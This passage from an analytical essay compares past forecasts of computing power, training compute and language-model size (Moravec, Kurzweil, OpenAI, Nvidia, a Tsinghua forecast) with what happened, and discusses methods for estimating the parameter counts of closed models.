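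So the combined doubling time, T, is given by:

1/T = 1/T_hardware + 1/T_algorithms

A threefold improvement each year halves the compute needed every 7.6 months. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, or 20.4 months. Together these give 1/20.4 + 1/7.6 = 0.181 doublings per month, so the combined doubling time is about 5.5 months. The table applies the formula to several estimates of algorithmic progress, with spending held constant.

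| Yearly improvement in methods | Halving time | Combined doubling time | Time for a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 months | 34 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 5.5 months | 9 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 3.8 months | 6 years |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 1.9 months | 3 years |

Suppose some ability would take a million times today's compute with today's methods. The Tsinghua forecast assumes that methods stay fixed, which puts the ability 34 years away at this rate of hardware progress. It would be nine years away if methods also improved threefold a year.

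None of this makes a model with 10^18 parameters trainable any sooner. In those nine years, hardware improves only about 42-fold, so even under the proportional rule, the largest trainable model would grow from 10^12 parameters to about 4 × 10^13. Better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 24,000, and the ability arrives early because a smaller model can reach it. A few methods, such as mixture-of-experts designs, reduce the compute needed to train a given number of parameters, but the published rates of algorithmic progress measure performance, not model size.

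The formula also assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate. Assuming a threefold gain every year for nine years extrapolates far beyond a short record. The 34-year and nine-year figures are more useful for showing how much the result depends on this assumption than as forecasts.

### How much compute recent models used

Kaplan, who works at a leading developer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

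At 20 tokens per parameter, training the forecast's starting model, with all 10^12 parameters active, would take slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. Training the forecast's smallest target model would take about 10^38 FLOP.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic has confirmed that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning. However, a commenter there points out that the figure covers "most" models, so the largest may well have used more. Anthropic may also be unusual. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

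If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train recent models, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress too. Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods any gain in ability that compute doesn't account for, so overestimating compute makes the contribution of methods look smaller. This affects the estimated yearly rate of progress only if the overestimates have grown over time, because an error of the same factor in every year would cancel out.

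Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As 机器之心 explains, developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But Kaplan doubts that the size of a single training run is a good guide to the resulting model's ability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run.

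Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes why better methods themselves depend on compute. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but they need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli uses a simple model of this:

rate of progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor can come from people or AI. Ten times as much labor on the same chips makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are one person's estimates, but the combined doubling time is less secure if progress in methods depends on chips as well as labor, because the formula treats hardware and methods as independent. If chips stopped getting cheaper and budgets stopped growing, researchers could run no more experiments each year than they do now, and methods would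 probably improve more slowly too.

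## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts that use hardware trends to predict the date of machine intelligence go back at least to 1974, so many of the predicted dates have now arrived. The early forecasts predicted when a computer as powerful as a human brain would be affordable. Later ones extrapolated the growth of neural networks, as the Tsinghua forecast does.

### Computers as powerful as a brain

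Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made several of the first forecasts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled estimating in 1974 that a brain performs about 10^12 operations a second, a million times as many as the computers AI researchers then used. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could build such a machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Nobody funded such a project, and he instead began to calculate when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware.

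Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain to 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, if costs kept falling at the same rate. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) put that rate at a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or one doubling every two years.

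The first prediction came true years early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10^13 operations a second and cost about $6 million. The second prediction is also ahead of schedule. In 2021 Nvidia offered a $149,000 workstation that ran at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or half that without the gain from skipping zeros. The lower speed works out to about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per $1,000, which is close to the target nine years early.

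*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the requirement again, to 10^14 instructions a second. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

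Moravec predicted that this much computing would cost $1,000 in the 2020s. The doubling time had fallen from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s, and he saw hints that it would fall further.

Moravec's curve implied that a billion FLOP/s would cost $1 in 2015, while Grace (2015) estimated the real price at $3. Grace treated 10^14 instructions as equivalent to about 4.3 × 10^13 FLOP. By Epoch AI's averages, AI chips first provided that many FLOP per second per $1,000 in late 2024. The curve implied this would happen around 2020, so it happened four or five years late but still within the decade Moravec named.

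This test is generous because it uses peak speeds and counts $1,000 worth of a $26,000 chip, which can't be bought in fractions. It also ignores memory. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and assumed this would continue, so a brain-equivalent machine would have 100 terabytes. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes, or about 3 gigabytes per $1,000, which is roughly 30,000 times too little. Ordinary memory is cheaper but much slower.

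Moravec also wrongly expected AI research to wait for cheap hardware, because he thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of people were available. Developers now spend about $1 billion on a single training run, because they can copy the finished model as often as they like. Moravec had noticed this advantage, and suggested that robots might learn on factory computers 1,000 times as powerful as their own. A billion dollars buys 38,000 H100s, which together are several hundred thousand times as powerful as the machine he considered equivalent to a human brain.

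His predicted dates for abilities were less accurate than those for hardware. In 1991 he expected household robots that could cook and clean between 2000 and 2010, and machines that also had human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. But reasoning came first, with AI systems proving new theorems in 2026, while robots that can cook a meal in an ordinary kitchen are still uncommon in homes.

### Kurzweil's faster curve

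The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2020. In a 2001 reply quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he kept that date for the hardware and expected the software around 2030.

In 2005, Kurzweil published two slightly different dates for when $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second. In an interview reproduced in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he expected this by around 2020, based on the semiconductor industry's projections. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave 2023 and expected the same power to cost one cent by 2037.

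In 2023, $1,000 spent on H100s bought about 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 300 times less than the 10^16 FLOP/s Kurzweil had forecast. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip still bought about 110 times less than he had forecast for 2023. Counting each 16-bit operation as four 4-bit ones would reduce that gap to a factor of nearly 30. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 FLOP/s between 2037 and 2039, about when Kurzweil expected that much computing power to cost one cent.

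Kurzweil's error came from assuming too short a doubling time. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, he assumed that computing power at constant cost doubled every year and that this growth was speeding up. Between 2005 and 2023, annual doubling gives 18 doublings, while doubling every two years gives nine. The nine extra doublings raise the forecast by a factor of 512, which is more than enough to account for the shortfall.

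Kurzweil's later dates depend even more on the speedup. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, in which $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Moravec's slower rate from 1991, a doubling every two years, is much closer to the measured rate for AI chips.

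### Counting artificial neurons

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the textbook *Deep Learning*, forecast the size of neural networks directly. They found that networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since researchers began using hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output. They wrote that unless new technology allowed faster growth, no network would have as many neurons as the human brain until at least the 2050s.

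The textbook's forecast was for the number of units, not parameters. GPT-3's published design has 96 layers with 49,152 inner units each, about 4.7 million in all. Kimi K2, from 2025, has 60 layers of 384 experts with 2,048 inner units each, or about 47 million. That tenfold increase in five years is a doubling about every 19 months, faster than the textbook's rate.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many as Kimi K2 has inner units. At one doubling every 2.4 years, networks would match the brain's number in about 2051. The forecast is therefore still plausible, though networks could get there a little sooner than forecast if the faster growth continues. Much of that growth came from the mixture-of-experts design. For any one token, Kimi K2 uses only about a fiftieth of its expert units, which is fewer units than GPT-3 uses.

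If parameters also doubled every 2.4 years, the three Tsinghua targets would be 48, 72 and 112 years away. This was the most cautious rate in any of these forecasts, and the forecast that used it came shortly before the fastest growth in the field's history.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI didn't give a date for any particular model, but it warned against assuming that the trend would soon stop.

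The estimated doubling time for training compute depends heavily on two systems. Compute grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, the doubling time would have been 4.1 months.

Growth in training compute had already slowed by the time GPT-3 came out in 2020. GPT-3 used only about twice OpenAI's compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, while keeping up with the trend would have required more than 500 times that figure.

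Lohn and Musser (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated what continuing the trend would cost. They concluded that the trend could last a few more years at most and might already have ended. They also pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating very many processors.

If compute doubles every 3.4 months while price-performance doubles every two years, spending has to double about every four months. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $5 million in mid-2020 to $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy, before the end of 2027.

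In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) measured the trend again with 123 systems. They found that compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months.

Epoch AI currently estimates that the compute used to train leading language models doubles every 5.2 months, which is close to the six-month trend and much faster than the ten-month one. In six years, compute grew about 10,000-fold, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have increased it 2.4 million-fold.

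Even 10,000-fold may be too high. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP would have used about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is a doubling roughly every nine months. Some developers may have used much more, so the true increase for the largest runs is probably between 320-fold and 10,000-fold.

### The 100-trillion-parameter model

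The most ambitious forecast of model size came from Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. In a keynote, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months (Nvidia, 2021). He expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023.

The slide behind this forecast plots seven language models from 2018 to 2020, starting with ELMo at 94 million parameters and ending with GPT-3 at 175 billion. This is an 1,860-fold increase, or 10.9 doublings, in 27 months, which gives the forecast's doubling time of two and a half months. GPT-3 strongly affects the result because it was ten times as large as Turing-NLG, released three months earlier. Without GPT-3, the doubling time would have been 3.2 months.

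Huang's predicted date was later than his growth rate implied. If model size had doubled every two and a half months from GPT-3 onward, models would have reached 100 trillion parameters in spring 2022. They would have passed the first Tsinghua target, 10^18 parameters, in January 2025, a month before the starting point of the 70-year forecast. They would reach the second target in early 2027 and the third in 2030.

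Other figures from the same keynote show how expensive this would have been. A trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, which consisted of four systems called SuperPODs. A full SuperPOD cost $60 million. Training a model 100 times as large in the same time, on the same amount of text, would take 400 SuperPODs, which would cost $24 billion. If the amount of text also grew 100-fold, the equipment would cost $2.4 trillion.

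The near-term part of the forecast was roughly right, because by the end of 2021 researchers had described a method for training models with several trillion parameters. But GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had only an estimated 1.8 trillion. BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter model doesn't count, because nobody reported training it to completion.

Nvidia had extrapolated from a period when developers were rapidly raising budgets from a low level and using most of the extra compute to make models larger. Neither trend could continue at that pace. Cotra's forecast from the previous year had included slower growth in spending for this reason.

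### Why models shrank

After GPT-4, leading models became smaller for a while. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If growth since GPT-3 had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion by then. (Erdil rounded up. Tenfold growth every 33 months gives about 8 trillion.)

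The companies hadn't published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. Chips read a model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, so a smaller model can usually answer faster and more cheaply. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens of output. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

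Erdil then calculated how fast rented chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew its profit margin.

Erdil gave four reasons for the change:

- Demand for AI products surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Once a company spends heavily on answering customers, it can save money by training a smaller model for longer. It can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.
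- The 2022 work of Hoffmann and colleagues persuaded developers to use more text and fewer parameters for a given amount of compute.
- Models began to reason at length before answering. If a model generates ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, speed and cost per token matter much more.
- Developers began training on text that other models had written. Generating good text takes compute, so a developer can spend more on training without making the model larger.

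Only the second reason concerns how best to spend a training budget. The others involve costs that a forecast of trainable model size leaves out. The largest model a company can train may be much larger than the one it wants to run for customers.

In Erdil's example, a company using 2024 hardware could have served a model with about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million tokens. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, costs $15 per million tokens. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that spent longer reasoning.

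Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation, probably due in early 2025, would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The first forecast should be checkable by now, but developers haven't published the model sizes needed. The second runs until about 2028, and the sizes disclosed so far are consistent with it.

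### From GPT-3 to Kimi K3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in May 2020, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in July 2026. That 16-fold increase is four doublings in about 6.1 years, or one about every 18 months. This appears to strongly support the Tsinghua forecast.

Other pairs of models give very different rates, however.

| Models compared | Growth in total parameters | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
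| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 1,500-fold | 2 years | 2.3 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (estimated size) | 10-fold | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| GPT-4 (estimated size) to Kimi K3 | 1.6-fold | 3.3 years | 5.2 years |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | 2.8-fold | 1 year | 8 months |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 16-fold | 6.1 years | 18 months |

The 18-month figure is an average over a fast period, a very slow one, and then renewed growth in open models. Ending the comparison a year earlier, with Kimi K2, would have given a doubling time of about two years.

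Active parameters fell by about 40 percent, from GPT-3's 175 billion to Kimi K3's 104 billion, whereas Zhan and colleagues assumed that models would get larger and train on the same amount of text. If Moonshot AI trained K3 on as much text as K2, the run used about 30 times as much compute as GPT-3, entirely because it used about 50 times as many tokens.

Memory is a more plausible link to hardware, although it doesn't explain an 18-month doubling time either. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and Kimi K3 takes up only four times as much because it uses 4 bits per parameter. The memory needed to store the model therefore doubled about every three years, close to the 3.29-year doubling time of memory on Nvidia's chips. With only two models to compare, this could also be a coincidence.

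Developers have a reason to keep adding parameters that their models rarely use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how many obscure facts models could recall, such as the year a particular bridge opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score considerably better than active parameters did. Between 2023 and 2026, models of a given size didn't get measurably better at recalling these facts, even though their reasoning improved.

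This suggests that total size will keep growing if customers value broad knowledge, but it doesn't imply any particular rate, so the match with the 18-month forecast is best treated as a coincidence. Budgets, the mixture-of-experts design and the use of fewer bits per number all pushed total size up, while the cost of serving customers held it down, and it happened to double four times over these six years.

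### The Tsinghua forecast so far

Kimi K3 is larger than the forecast's maximums of 1.9 trillion parameters for July 2026 and 2.3 trillion for December. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI describes it as the first open model in the three-trillion class, but acknowledges that the best closed models perform better. The sizes of those closed models are unknown, so the largest existing model may be considerably larger than Kimi K3.

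Growth would look slower than forecast if the forecast had started from GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, developers had already passed 10^12 parameters almost two years before the forecast began. Doubling GPT-4's size every 18 months from that date gives 8.4 trillion parameters by July 2026, three times the size of Kimi K3.

Models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters are also reportedly in training. The forecast puts those sizes at about the end of 2028 and early 2030, so if developers finish both models in 2027, they will be roughly two and three years ahead of it. A three-year lead is small for the 70-year target, and Nvidia's forecast shows the risk of treating a short burst of growth as a new trend.

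The forecast is less than two years old, which is time for little more than one of its 46.5 doublings. A twofold or threefold difference between the forecast and the outcome is therefore almost no evidence about the remaining 45. The early record is more informative about the forecast's premises, which have fared badly because developers have spent much more on each generation and have used the extra compute mostly for text and reinforcement learning.

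### Sizes that nobody publishes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Outsiders can estimate the number from a model's price and speed, as Erdil did, or from its factual knowledge.

Li's test takes the second approach. Earlier research suggests that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that stores more facts should need more parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty and gave them to open models of known size. In the current version of the paper, each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The test then uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

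The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the analysis and found two problems. One was that the code didn't let a model's score on any level of difficulty fall below zero, although the paper said it could. Li's method deducted points for wrong answers, so this floor most helped small models, which guess wrongly more often. The fitted line became too flat, and a modest lead in score translated into a huge difference in estimated size.

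The researchers also flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. For example, some asked about a person who shared a name with other researchers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers also cautioned against trusting the new figure, and saw the large change mainly as evidence that the method was unreliable.

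Li agreed, and in a reply he listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size from several reasonable ways to score the answers and fit the line. They ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper removes 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and estimates 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

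The method can be inaccurate even for models whose size is known. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters, but the original version of the method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected version 680 billion. Above a trillion parameters, the corrected version's trend line is based on only two models. Refusals can also lower an estimate, because they look the same as not knowing the answer. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which he attributes mostly to the later models refusing more questions.

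The two approaches also give different estimates of how much models shrank after GPT-4. Li's revised line implies about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4 and 390 billion for GPT-4o, a reduction of less than 40 percent. Erdil's figures imply a reduction of almost 90 percent. GPT-4o is smaller by both estimates, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the usual figures suggest.

This uncertainty is large enough to change whether a forecast looks accurate. The next table shows the doubling time from GPT-3 to GPT-5.5, which was available by April 2026, and the result of applying it to the largest Tsinghua target.

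| Source of the GPT-5.5 estimate | Parameters | Doubling time since GPT-3 | Wait for 10^26 from 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 12 months | 48 years |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 15 months | 58 years |
| *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* | 1.5 trillion | 23 months | 90 years |

The same model is evidence that sizes have grown faster or slower than the Tsinghua forecast assumes, depending on which estimate of its size is used. Forecasts of hardware prices are much easier to check, because chip makers publish speeds and buyers know what they paid.

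### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Doubling time assumed | Prediction | Outcome | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2 years | 10^13 operations a second for $1,000 by 2030 | Nearly reached in 2021 | None for speed |
| Moravec, 1998 | 12 months | 10^14 instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Reached in late 2024, at peak speed | Memory would keep pace with speed, and AI would wait for cheap hardware |
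| Kurzweil, 2005 | 12 months or less | 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 by 2023 | 300 times too little | Progress would keep speeding up |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016 | 2.4 years | As many neurons as a human brain no earlier than the 2050s | Still plausible | None so far, though growth has been faster |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 3.4 months | Rapid growth in training compute could continue | About 10,000-fold growth in six years instead of 2.4 million-fold | Spending could keep rising as fast |
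| Nvidia, 2021 | 2.5 months | 100 trillion parameters by 2023 | About 1.8 trillion | Budgets would keep rising as fast, and larger models would be the best use of them |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 18 months | 1.9 trillion parameters by July 2026 | At least 2.8 trillion | Spending would stay constant, and extra compute would go into size |
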